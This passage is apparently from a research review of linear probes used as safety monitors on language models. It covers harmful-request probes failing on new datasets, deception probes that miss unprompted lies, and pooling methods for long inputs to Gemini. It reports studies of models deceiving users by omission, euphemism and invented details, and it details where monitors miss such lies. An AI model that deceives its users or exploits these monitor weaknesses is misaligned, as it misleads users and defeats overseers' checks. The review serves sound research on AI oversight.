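The same calculation gives upper limits on AUC between 0.83 and 0.95 for the fourteen probes. A probe with 99% accuracy on both classes must have an AUC of at least 0.98, so all of them ranked examples less well on the new data. The percentages don't show how much less well. If the scores followed bell curves of equal spread, the nine probes that flagged more of Dolly than of HarmBench would be ranking worse than chance. But the same percentages could also come from probes that rank fairly well and have a badly placed threshold.

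The choice of training data may explain much of the failure. Both harmful training sets, BeaverTailsEval and the Forbidden Question Set, seem to consist of questions. *BeaverTails*, the paper on the dataset BeaverTailsEval is named after, describes a collection of question-answer pairs, and PyRIT, a software toolkit for testing AI systems, loads each item of the Forbidden Question Set from a field called "question". The harmless Alpaca prompts are instructions, for example to give three tips for staying healthy. A probe trained on these datasets could separate harmful from harmless prompts by detecting only whether a prompt is a question. It would then miss AdvBench's harmful instructions, such as one to suggest ways of obtaining firearms illegally, and flag some of Dolly's harmless questions, such as one about the difference between hardwood and softwood. The results fit this pattern, and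 HarmBench would fit it too if most of its prompts are instructions. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation by counting how many of the flagged Dolly prompts are questions.

If this explanation is right, the experiment is better evidence against training a probe on two mismatched datasets than against probes in general. Fomin's results also support this. He assembled datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, emails with hidden instructions and ordinary prompts, then repeatedly trained a probe on all but one and tested it on the one left out. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when each was left out of training, and it flagged only 0.4% of Dolly. Wang and colleagues' better probe on the same model caught 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench while flagging 14% of Dolly. Some of the improvement on AdvBench comes from having HarmBench in the training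 data. When Fomin left out both, the share of their prompts caught fell from about 70% to 45%.

When Fomin's probes were tested on datasets left out of training, their pooled AUC was between 0.83 and 0.92 for four models, compared with more than 0.99 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the drop amounts to halving the class separation, from about 3.8 to 1.9. The pooled AUC may slightly exaggerate the loss because it combines scores from differently trained probes, whose scales may not match. Still, a probe trained on many sources seems to lose a good part, but not all, of its ranking ability on a new source.

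The influence of style is hard to remove after the fact. Fomin deleted from the activations the 16 directions that best predicted which dataset a prompt came from. Accuracy on new datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, whereas deleting random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy should have risen if the 16 directions had carried only style, so they seem to carry information about harm as well. Six other remedies, including giving small datasets more weight in training, changed accuracy by at most one point.

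### Harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

Wang and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of a prompt's content from that of its wording. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewrites as harmful, depending on the model and the datasets. (The paper is inconsistent about which answer counts as correct, but only this reading fits its later discussion.) Logistic regression and a small neural network made nearly the same errors on the rewrites as the support vector machine, so the choice of classifier does not explain these errors.

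GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench to change their form. The share that the probes flagged fell from 64–79% to 0–17%. Since the content was harmless in both versions, the drop must come from the form. This is the best evidence in the paper that probes use shortcuts. It doesn't depend on the difference between questions and instructions, because AdvBench and the harmless Alpaca prompts are both instructions.

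It is less clear whether the probes also respond to harm. In the linear model from the previous section, harm adds a vector a. If the style of the harmful dataset replaces the decision to refuse and adds a vector c, a harmless Alpaca prompt scores 0, an original harmful prompt scores |a|² + |c|², and its harmless rewrite scores |c|². With the threshold halfway between the two training groups, the probe flags the rewrite whenever c is longer than a, even though removing the harm has lowered the score. A high share of flagged rewrites therefore means that style outweighs harm. That is a problem for a safety filter, but harm may still contribute substantially to the score. Comparing the scores of each original prompt and its rewrite would measure that contribution.

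The experiment also didn't test paraphrased harmful prompts. If the probes flagged them, they would be responding to harm even in an unfamiliar style. The HarmBench and AdvBench results come closest to this test. The probes caught few harmful prompts there, but they had been trained on different data, which confounded questions with harm.

Vocabulary matters too. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless ways. But these prompts also differ in style from the harmless training prompts, so this result again doesn't separate the effect of words from that of style.

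When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether each prompt was safe, the models classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts correctly in each of four datasets, including HarmBench. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to detect it. That is plausible, but the direct question may also lead the model to work out the answer. Without that question, the activations may contain less information about harmfulness, or may contain it in a form that the probe did not learn to use from this training data. Zhao and colleagues' results in the previous section favour the second explanation, at least in part, because they found a harmfulness signal at the end of the instruction without asking the model anything.

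### Text-only baselines on XSTest and OR-Bench

Tsatsos ran the comparison on prompts that make word counting difficult. He mainly wanted to know whether a probe still works after the model changes, but he first tested his probes on four base models, which have learned to continue text but haven't yet been trained as chat assistants. He trained each probe on XSTest and tested it on types of prompt it hadn't seen. He always put a harmless type and its harmful counterpart into the test set together, so the probe could not learn that a particular alarming word was safe.

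Tsatsos trained the text-only classifiers on the same prompts as the probes. The classifier using word counts had an AUC of 0.68, the one using sequences of three to five characters had an AUC of 0.73, and prompt length alone did no better than chance. The probes had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.93, so the activations contained something about harmfulness that these classifiers couldn't get from the text. Tsatsos then trained the probes and the text classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful, all from OR-Bench.

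| Classifier | AUC on XSTest | AUC on OR-Bench | Toxic prompts flagged in OR-Bench | Harmless prompts flagged in OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 67% | 29% |
| Probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 59% | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 70% | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5 32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 81% | 29% |
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | | |

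The probes' lead over the text classifier was 0.15 to 0.20 AUC on XSTest and 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench, where Llama 3.1 8B's lead was small enough to be due to chance. When AUC is converted to class separation, the largest model's lead also shrank, from 1.24 to 0.90, although its AUC lead was 0.20 on both datasets. Llama's lead in class separation fell from about 1.0 to 0.1.

The probes did worse on OR-Bench than on XSTest partly because they ranked prompts less accurately and partly because the threshold no longer suited the scores, and Tsatsos's figures give some evidence of both. The lower AUCs reflect the worse ranking. For the threshold, he chose the value at which a probe catches 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, and the probes then caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. For Qwen2.5 32B, recall fell from 90% to 34% while the AUC was still 0.84. Someone who saw only the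 recall, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, would think that the probe had stopped working. Part of the fall in recall may, however, come from how the threshold was set. The probes had trained on all of XSTest, and a probe tends to give more extreme scores to prompts it has trained on than to new ones. If Tsatsos used those scores to set the threshold, it would have been too high for any new dataset.

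A probe's measured performance depends heavily on which harmless prompts it is tested on. When Tsatsos replaced the harmless OR-Bench prompts with ordinary Alpaca instructions, the same probes had AUCs between 0.94 and 0.998, and at the default threshold they flagged at most 3% of the Alpaca prompts. The Llama probe is thus excellent at distinguishing toxic requests from everyday ones, but mediocre when the harmless requests sound toxic. A benchmark that mixes harmful prompts with everyday instructions tests only the easier task.

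The probes flagged 29% to 42% of the OR-Bench prompts labelled harmless, but some of these may really be toxic because the labels in the hard subset are uncertain. Several chat models had refused these prompts, so a high score that is an error for a harm detector might be a correct prediction for a refusal probe. Tsatsos's prompt labels don't show whether a probe trained on refusals would be right to flag the same prompts.

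### A baseline that beat the probe

A text-only baseline can also do better than a probe, as it did in *Before the Choice*. Gemma 4 31B read descriptions of small graphs with two branches and chose the branch that led to the larger reward. The probe's task was to identify, from the activations just before the answer, a particular state on the branch the model had not chosen. There were six candidate states, and the probe had to be right on both of two matched graphs, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. The probe was right on 2% of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used seven features of the text plus the model's choice was right on 19.5%.

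The 2% reflects a failure of the probe, so it is very weak evidence about the model and does not show that the model represents only the path it takes. In follow-up tests, the probe could not even identify states named outright in the prompt, which a text classifier found easily. The probe described each candidate by the model's input vectors for its label, taken out of context, and this was apparently too little to connect the label with its place in the graph. Simple linear probes on the same model could read its choice almost perfectly. Without the text baseline, it would have been easier to mistake the probe's failure for a finding about the activations.

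Describing each candidate by its activation in context raised the success rate on the development data to about 69% of pairs. But this introduced a new shortcut, because there were only two states at the relevant depth, one on each branch. A control that found the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one succeeded in 82% of pairs.

The last version of the experiment removed this shortcut by using pairs of graphs in which the model's choice, the two candidate labels and their activations in context are identical, but the correct answer switches from one candidate to the other. A decoder with only these inputs must give the same answer for both graphs, so it is right at most half the time. The probe also received the activations just before the answer, and was right 52% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The same kind of probe had just passed a sensitivity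 test, identifying a state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates 89% of the time, so this exploratory result is some evidence that information about the correct answer was absent or hard to extract at that point.

Pairs like these have an advantage over an ordinary text-only baseline, because even a stronger classifier can't overtake the probe using only the inputs that stay the same. They can't rule out every text-based explanation, since a classifier that read the whole graph could still work out the answer. XSTest's matched pairs apply the same idea more loosely. The words around the alarming one still differ enough for Tsatsos's best text-only classifier to do better than chance.

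## Deception probes on cases unlike their training examples

Wang and colleagues found that probes for harmful requests lost much of their accuracy on prompts from new sources, as did Fomin. Deception probes face the same kind of distribution shift, and their labels are less certain. Whether an answer deceives depends on what information the model had and on how much the answer can leave out before it misleads.

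Small choices in labelling can change how many answers count as deceptive. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o judge the same 200 answers from Llama 3.1 8B under two sets of instructions. It classed 23.5% as deceptive under one and 30.0% under the other. Sometimes the test is faulty. In *Position*, a paper calling for stronger evidence in research on human-like misbehaviour in AI, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) checked the 150 scenarios of a benchmark called DeceptionBench. In 27 of them, at least one version of the prompt omits the fact that the model is supposed to lie about. In one, the model has to show the tax authority a certificate for a charitable donation, but the prompt leaves out the fact that nobody made the donation.

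### False statements, lies and instructions to deceive

If a model writes that the 1969 Moon landing was filmed in a studio, the statement is false, but it is a lie only if it contradicts what the model takes to be true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) measure this by asking the model the same question five times as an ordinary assistant, with no incentive to lie. If the model answers consistently, they call that answer its default belief.

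An instruction to deceive is part of the input, usually in the system prompt, the text a developer puts before the conversation. A label that records the instruction is therefore a prompt label. The model may still ignore the instruction, or try to lie but give the correct answer by accident. In unprompted deception, the model misleads the user although nothing in the input tells it to. A safety monitor mostly needs to catch unprompted deception, since people who tell a model to lie don't need a probe to detect their own instruction.

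The best-known deception probes are those Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built for Llama 3.3 70B. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main one was trained. The researchers insert a short fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as the model's response, once after a system prompt to pretend to be an honest person and once after a prompt to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probe learns to distinguish the two conditions from the activations on the response, excluding its last five tokens, so the text breaks off before the fact is complete. Both classes contain exactly the same responses, so the probe can't rely on differences in their text. But the model hasn't told a lie in either class, and the labels record only which instruction it was given.

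*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) has the model write its own answers to factual questions and labels them by whether the system prompt asked for false ones. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained detectors on several kinds of data. Most of their work uses DolusChat, a collection of prompts that each give the model a role and some facts, one of them sensitive, followed by a user's question. Each prompt comes with a truthful and a deceptive response. People or other models wrote these responses in advance for the off-policy version, and the model under study wrote them for the on-policy version.

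| Probe | Deceptive examples in training | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed-Pairs probe, tested by Gupta and colleagues | The start of a fact, inserted after an instruction to be deceptive | The instruction |
| Roleplaying probe, tested by Gupta and colleagues | Responses in the role of a character with a reason to lie | A lie told in a role |
| Main probe of Kumar | The model's answers after an instruction to answer falsely | The instruction |
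| True-false detector of Hollinsworth and colleagues | False one-sentence facts, inserted as the response | A false statement |
| Off-policy DolusChat detector of Hollinsworth and colleagues | Deceptive responses that people or other models wrote | Deception, given the facts in the prompt |
| On-policy DolusChat detector of Hollinsworth and colleagues | The model's own deceptive responses, mostly written on instruction | Deception, given the facts in the prompt |

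None of these probes was trained mainly on examples of a model deceiving of its own accord, so using them to monitor for such deception is already a distribution shift.

### Sarcasm, recital and role-play

Gupta and colleagues tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on responses that contain falsehoods without any attempt to fool the user. In some, the model completes a sentence sarcastically, plays a game in which only wrong answers are allowed, or speaks as a medieval peasant or a visiting alien. In others, the model takes a deceptive line from the role-play data and recites it as an actor, paraphrases it, or translates it into Spanish. The researchers labelled all of these responses honest, so any response a probe flags counts as a false positive.

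Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the responses in the sarcasm, wrong-answer and recital tests, and in a further test with counterfactual statements. They flagged fewer than 36% in the alien, paraphrase and translation tests. The Roleplaying probe flagged 96% of the medieval peasant's statements, while the Instructed-Pairs probe flagged 4%.

The probes flagged recitals more often than translations, even though both tests put a deceptive line in the model's response, which suggests that the line alone doesn't trigger them. In the recital test, the model also plays the person who is lying, and the example that Gupta and colleagues print describes his excuse as fabricated. The probes therefore seem to respond at least partly to the role of a liar or to words about lying. The scoring method could also explain the difference, because each score is an average over the whole response. A paraphrase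 often comes with an introduction and a closing comment in the model's ordinary voice, which would lower the average. The low rate for the alien may simply be due to some of his statements being true, such as his answer that Russia is the largest country.

A different threshold might help, as with Wang and colleagues' probes, but at the thresholds tested, either probe would be close to useless for monitoring a model that writes fiction or jokes.

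Whether a probe is wrong to flag the medieval peasant depends on the definition of lying. Gupta and colleagues count his false beliefs as honest because nobody is trying to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues, whose own personas include a medieval physician, count any statement that contradicts the model's default belief as a lie, even in character, because the user sees the same false content either way. No probe can do well under both definitions, since flagging such characters is an error under the first and correct under the second. A developer therefore has to choose a definition before choosing a probe.

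von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model answered about 1,500 yes-or-no questions twice, once as an ordinary assistant and once as one of 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther or an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. They kept only questions on which all three models gave the correct answer as an assistant and the false one in character.

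In this form, the system prompt reveals the label, because every false answer follows a persona prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the persona prompt. For example, a flat-earther's system prompt is followed by the statement that the Earth is round in one case and flat in the other, and a probe must rank the two by truth. They tested eight linear probes from earlier work, and many failed to identify the false answers, particularly in this shared-prompt version, where a true answer is out of character.

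To find out what the probes were detecting, von Klinski and colleagues built three small datasets that reverse the usual correlation between truth and some other property.

- Compliance: the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The wrong answer, [11], follows the formatting instruction, and the right answer, (13), breaks it.
- Likelihood: the prompt contains a scoring rule that rewards wrong answers and several examples that follow it, so the model is more likely to produce a wrong answer next.
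- Persona belief: the system prompt gives the model a character who privately believes something false, for example that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't ask the model to express this belief.

A probe that has learned to detect compliance, likelihood or the character's belief instead of truth ranks the answers in the wrong order. Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one test.

The researchers then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with an instruction. It passed all three tests and had the best overall results on the personas. Its success on the compliance test is weaker evidence than the other results, because its training data directly addressed the confusion that test checks for. The persona results are more encouraging, because the claims of flat-earthers and Ptolemaic astronomers are very different from the elementary facts it was trained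 on.

### Changes of style and authorship

A deception probe can also fail when only the tone of the answers changes. Kumar trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, using 1,000 honest and 1,000 "deceptive" answers to factual questions. On held-out answers from the same data, the AUC was at least 0.998 for every size. He then had the models answer in eight styles, including those of a pirate, a child, an academic and a robot, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. On these answers, the 27B model's probe fell to chance, and probes on larger models were more vulnerable than those on smaller ones.

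Adding some variety to the training data fixed most of this. Kumar retrained the 4B and 27B probes on the original data plus answers in pirate, formal, robotic and poetic styles, and tested them on Shakespearean, childlike, slangy and sarcastic answers. Mean AUC on these new styles was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The activations already contained the information, and the difference between large and small models came from the narrow training data.

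But this information may be about the instruction to lie rather than about lying. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct, because the model gave the right answer despite the instruction. Kumar's original probes scored these correct answers like lies, although a lie detector should score them like honest answers. For the 4B model, the AUC was 0.998 on instructed answers that were false and 0.999 on those that were correct. For the 27B model, the figures were 1.000 and 0.998.

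Suppose a probe perfectly detects an instruction to lie, and is tested on 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 answers given after that instruction, 350 of which are correct. If the label is whether the model answered falsely, 650 answers are positive and 1,350 are negative. The probe gives the 350 correct answers after the instruction the same score as the false ones, so its AUC is (1,000 + 175)/1,350 ≈ 0.87, and 35% of the answers it flags are false alarms. If the label is the instruction, the same probe has an AUC of 1.

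Kumar points out that the probe could be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, and that merely detecting the prompt would produce the same scores. A text-only baseline did little better than chance on this data, but its input can't have included the system prompts, because they reveal the label. The good results on new styles don't distinguish between these explanations either. The system prompt asks for deception in every style, so training on more styles could produce a better detector of that request.

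A detector's accuracy also depends on who wrote the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on off-policy responses, which the model being probed had not written. When they applied it to Llama 3.1 8B's own responses, the false positive rate rose sharply. With the threshold set to catch nearly all lies, it flagged more than half of the truthful responses. They also trained detectors on MASK, a dataset in which the system prompt pressures the model to lie, and tested them on DolusChat. These detectors worked fairly well on Llama models. On Qwen3 models, they flagged over 30% of truthful responses when set to catch 90% of deceptive ones. Detectors trained on DolusChat flagged under 3%, except on the smallest models. In the same comparison, class separation fell from at least 3.2 with DolusChat training to at most 1.8 with MASK training.

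### Prompted and unprompted deception

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their detectors on lies that the models told without being asked to. They sampled responses to DolusChat prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B until each prompt had one response that GPT-4o-mini judged truthful and one that it judged deceptive. Chat models seldom deceive users without being asked, so the researchers usually added an instruction to the system prompt, such as simply asking the model to be deceptive. In the held-out data, 271 of the 8B model's 2,979 deceptive responses and 122 of the 70B model's 2,928 were produced without any such instruction.

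For each model, the researchers tested two linear detectors, one trained on the model's own responses and one on off-policy responses. Both used activations from the middle layer at the last token of the response. Because models may deceive spontaneously only in certain scenarios, the researchers compared each deceptive response with the truthful response to the same prompt. Their paired AUC is the share of these pairs in which the deceptive response scores higher.

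| Model | Detector's training responses | Paired AUC, unprompted deception |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | On-policy | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off-policy | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | On-policy | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Off-policy | 0.53 |

On prompted deception, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. Random guessing would give an AUC between 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of experiments with 271 pairs, and between 0.41 and 0.59 with 122 pairs. The off-policy detectors are therefore indistinguishable from guessing on unprompted lies, while the on-policy ones do somewhat better. Only 9% of the 8B model's unprompted lies and 2% of the 70B model's scored above the threshold used in the study.

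This does not show in the AUCs over all deceptive responses, which were 0.94 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model. An AUC over several kinds of positive case is the average of the AUCs for each kind, weighted by how common each kind is. Unprompted lies make up 9% of the 8B model's deceptive responses and 4% of the 70B model's. A detector that was perfect on prompted lies and no better than chance on unprompted ones would therefore have an overall AUC of 0.95 for the 8B model and 0.98 for the 70B model.

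The lies the detector missed are subtle, so Hollinsworth and colleagues do not conclude that it is broken. The model leaves something out, uses a euphemism or invents reassuring details. In one case, a refugee shelter has received only 60% of its promised food. In the response labelled deceptive, the model claims that the programme is meeting 82% of its commitments but also reports the 40% shortfall. In another case, explosives have passed through a logistics system undetected, and the model discloses this in nearly the same words in both the "truthful" and "deceptive" responses. The detector scored both at 0.09.

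Some of these labels may be wrong. The researchers kept sampling until the judge found a deceptive response, and this tends to collect the judge's mistakes when the model has no instruction to lie. If the detector has a paired AUC of 0.95 on real lies and 0.5 on responses wrongly labelled as lies, about three quarters of the 8B model's unprompted lies would have to be mislabelled to lower its on-policy result to 0.61, and about half of the 70B model's to lower its result to 0.72. Label errors on that scale seem unlikely, but a smaller number could explain part of the gap.

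Prompted lies may also be unusually easy to detect. The researchers showed the instruction to deceive only while the model was generating its response, so the detectors apparently had to rely on what the model wrote. Some of the deceptive responses are theatrical. One opens with a stage direction for a nervous smile, and in another the assistant leans in and speaks in a hushed tone. A detector could distinguish these from truthful responses with little information about deception. The gap in detection between prompted and unprompted lies could come from how blatant the lies are, how theatrical they are, or what the model computes when it lies without being told to. The study doesn't separate these causes.

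### One deception signal or several

Models may have a single internal signal for deception, and these probes may fail because their training data don't isolate it from styles, instructions and roles. If so, the probes need more varied training data. Alternatively, different kinds of deception may have different signals, so a probe trained on one kind has nothing to detect in another. In that case, each kind needs its own probe.

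Natarajan and colleagues argue for using separate probes for different kinds of deception. They trained 2,000 instruction-pair probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, the facts, the layer and the tokens used. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, and no other factor explained more than 3%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the choice of system prompts explained 71.0%. They then wrote prompt pairs for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and dishonesty under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

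| Choice of probe | Mean AUC over ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Original pair of prompts | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate validation data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset, chosen after testing | 0.797 |

The gains were uneven. On a dataset of straightforward lies told on instruction, the AUC was already 0.984 and rose by only 0.001. On the part of MASK about well-known facts, the AUC rose from 0.374 to 0.697 with a pair of prompts about dishonesty under pressure. Those prompts suit the dataset, which is some evidence that the gain is real.

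The 0.797 overestimates what a developer could achieve, however, because Natarajan and colleagues used the test data to pick each winner from 23 probes. Even if all 23 were equally good, the best of 23 independent scores would be expected to lie about 1.9 standard deviations above their average. The researchers report that matched probes often beat the original one on synthetic data, where the kind of deception is known beforehand, which suggests that some of the advantage would remain.

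Kumar's results on transfer between datasets also seem to support the view that there are several deception signals. On Gemma 3 27B, his probe trained on instructed false answers had an AUC of 0.46 on role-play and 0.15 on MASK, although probes trained on each of those datasets separated its classes perfectly. Using the best layer for the new dataset did not help. An AUC of 0.15 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so something in the activations must distinguish the classes in both the instructed false answers and MASK, but in opposite directions.

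A single signal with badly matched training data can produce such a reversal. Suppose that deception always adds a vector a to the activation, and that the deceptive examples in dataset i also share an accidental feature, cᵢ, at a right angle to a. A probe trained on the first dataset has w = a + c₁. In the second dataset, the average scores of deceptive and honest examples differ by

(a + c₁)·(a + c₂) = |a|² + c₁·c₂.

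If the directions of the accidental features are opposed enough, this is negative and the AUC falls below 0.5, even though a is the same everywhere. Failed transfer between two datasets is therefore consistent with both readings.

Kumar also rejects the single-direction hypothesis because a probe restricted to the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, has an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that direction may have nothing to do with deception. His full linear probe also scores activations along a single direction, w, and has an AUC of at least 0.998 on the same data.

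The two readings do make different predictions about varied training data. Suppose a probe is trained on n datasets whose accidental features are all at right angles and equally long, and that scores vary equally in all directions. If there is one signal, the class separation on a new dataset, as a share of the best achievable, is

1/√(1 + |c|²/(n|a|²)).

This share is 32% with one training dataset and 87% with 28 datasets when the accidental features are three times as long as a. If each kind of deception has its own signal, at a right angle to the others, the expected separation on a new kind is zero, no matter how many other kinds are in the training data.

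Some evidence suggests that training on varied examples helps probes detect new kinds of lie. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a probe trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples. The test cases were lies that models told in pursuit of their own goals, after researchers had trained them to deceive. The probe distinguished these lies from honest answers to control questions with a median AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for an earlier probe trained on one model's answers about where famous cities are. The new probe also reads many tokens at six layers, while the old one reads a single token at one layer, and the paper does not fully separate the effects of these differences. The lies may also be easier to detect than most, because the models revealed their goals in their written reasoning.

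The earlier probe comes from *Did you lie?* (2026). After the model responds, the researchers ask whether it has just lied and read the activation at its yes-or-no answer. This could make different kinds of deception look more alike, because a denial may involve the same signal whatever the original lie was about. They compared their probe with the Apollo probe, named after the organisation where Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues worked, on a task in which a system prompt has Qwen 3.5 27B keep a secret about gender. The Apollo probe's AUC was 0.68, down from 0.91 on a more general set of deceptive responses, while the *Did you lie?* probe scored 0.90 to 0.93. Results differed between models when Hollinsworth and colleagues added a similar exchange with the model's answer already filled in. It greatly improved their true-false detector on Llama but made detectors on Qwen slightly or moderately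 worse.

An experiment that leaves whole kinds of deception out of a probe's training data could show whether deception has one signal or several. Researchers would collect prompted and unprompted examples of many kinds of deception, such as lies of omission, fabrications, lies under pressure and deliberate underperformance on tests. They would pair each deceptive response with an honest response to the same system prompt, as in von Klinski and colleagues' shared-prompt test, and rewrite both in several styles. Human judges would check the labels and rate how blatant each deception is. The researchers would then train a probe on all kinds except one, test it on the kind left out, and compare it with a probe trained on that kind alone.

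If all kinds of deception share one signal, the general probe's score on the left-out kind should approach the specialised probe's as more kinds are added to the general probe's training data. If there are several signals, the general probe should stay near chance on the left-out kind until it is trained on examples of that kind. A low score for both probes would mean that the signal is absent or that a linear probe can't extract it.

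The same data would show why unprompted lies are hard to detect. If equally blatant lies score the same whether or not the model was instructed to lie, the probe misses unprompted lies because they are subtler. If blatant unprompted lies still score low, researchers could train a probe on unprompted lies alone and test it on new ones. The 271 and 122 cases that Hollinsworth and colleagues found are probably too few for this, because each activation contains thousands of numbers.

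## Longer inputs, other languages and rare behaviours

Deception probes may miss unprompted lies because those lies differ from the ones in the training data. A probe can also fail when the content it should detect stays the same but the surrounding text or the language changes. For example, it may miss a request for help with a cyberattack that comes after a million tokens of code or is translated into Indonesian.

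### Combining the scores of many tokens

A model computes an activation for every token, but a monitor needs a single score for the whole input. Many of the probes described so far read only the last token or the last few, which works if the model has carried the relevant information to those tokens. A probe can instead score every token and pool the scores, or combine them into one number. How well pooling works depends on the length of the input.

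Suppose an input contains a harmful request 50 tokens long and is otherwise harmless. A linear probe gives each token of the request a score of 4. The scores of the other tokens are normally distributed, with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Pooling | Threshold | Score with the request, 100 tokens in all | Score with the request, 100,000 tokens in all | False alarms, 100 harmless tokens | False alarms, 100,000 harmless tokens |
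|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.5 | −1.0 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Maximum | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3% | 96% |
| Attention | 0 | 4.0 | −0.7 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Highest mean of 10 neighbouring tokens | 3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | about 0% | about 0% |

Taking the mean score across tokens dilutes the harmful request. In the long input, the harmful tokens raise the mean by only 0.0025, and harmless documents surely differ from each other by more than that, so a lower threshold would not help much. Taking the maximum can cause false alarms on long inputs. A harmless token scores above 3 only about three times in 100,000, but a harmless input of 100,000 tokens would contain about three such tokens on average.

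An attention probe learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average. In the table, each harmful token gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, which is enough in the short input. In the long one, the harmless tokens still get 93% of the total weight because there are so many of them. Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest average avoids both problems, since one stray token can't raise a window's average by much. However, the table overstates how well this method works, because its figures are based on the assumption that neighbouring tokens' scores are independent. In real text, a high-scoring harmless token often has high-scoring neighbours.

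### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares these kinds of pooling on real activations. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and predict whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack. The researchers trained most of them only on short inputs and set their thresholds on short inputs too. For the long test inputs, they combined short requests with whole code repositories, placing each harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. The long harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while the short harmful requests had fewer than 10,000.

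The researchers proposed two new probe designs. MultiMax computes several scores for each token, takes the maximum of each score over the whole input, and adds up the maxima. The rolling attention probe computes an attention-weighted average within every ten-token window and takes the highest average. The researchers compared both with earlier designs, including a running average that gives half the weight to the newest token and half to all earlier tokens. The error rates below are in percent.

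| Probe | Short harmful, missed | Long harmful, missed | Long harmless, flagged | Multi-turn harmful, missed | Multi-turn harmless, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Highest running average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| MultiMax, 20 scores per token | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 20.9 | 9.8 |
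| Rolling attention | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |

The mean probe missed nearly every harmful request in long inputs, and the attention probe missed most of them. The paper's text describes the attention probe's weakness on long inputs as a tendency to raise false alarms, but in these results it flagged no long harmless inputs. Probes that take a maximum caught almost every harmful request, but some also flagged many harmless inputs. The one that flagged the most adds up 20 maxima, each of which tends to rise as the input gets longer.

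Because the thresholds come from short inputs, these errors can reflect either a poorly placed threshold or weaker separation between the classes. Converting the error rates to class separation gives a rough idea of which is responsible. Between short and long inputs, the running-average probe's separation fell only from about 3.5 to 3.2, so a higher threshold for long inputs would probably remove most of its false alarms. The mean probe's separation fell from about 3.4 to 0.2, so no threshold could make it accurate if the scores follow bell curves of equal spread.

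The rolling attention probe did nearly as well on long inputs as the attention probe trained on them, so the activations in long inputs must still contain the information in a form that a probe trained on short inputs can read with the right pooling. Training on long inputs cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fit into the chips' memory. The rolling probe's result is probably a little optimistic, since the researchers chose it after comparing designs on the test data, including the long inputs. Their long inputs are also artificial, with a single request attached to code. A long conversation or a legal contract might cause different errors.

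Long inputs seem to be a problem for some language models that read the text, as well as for probes. When prompted to classify the same inputs, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% of the long harmful ones, while the smaller Flash Lite missed 55%.

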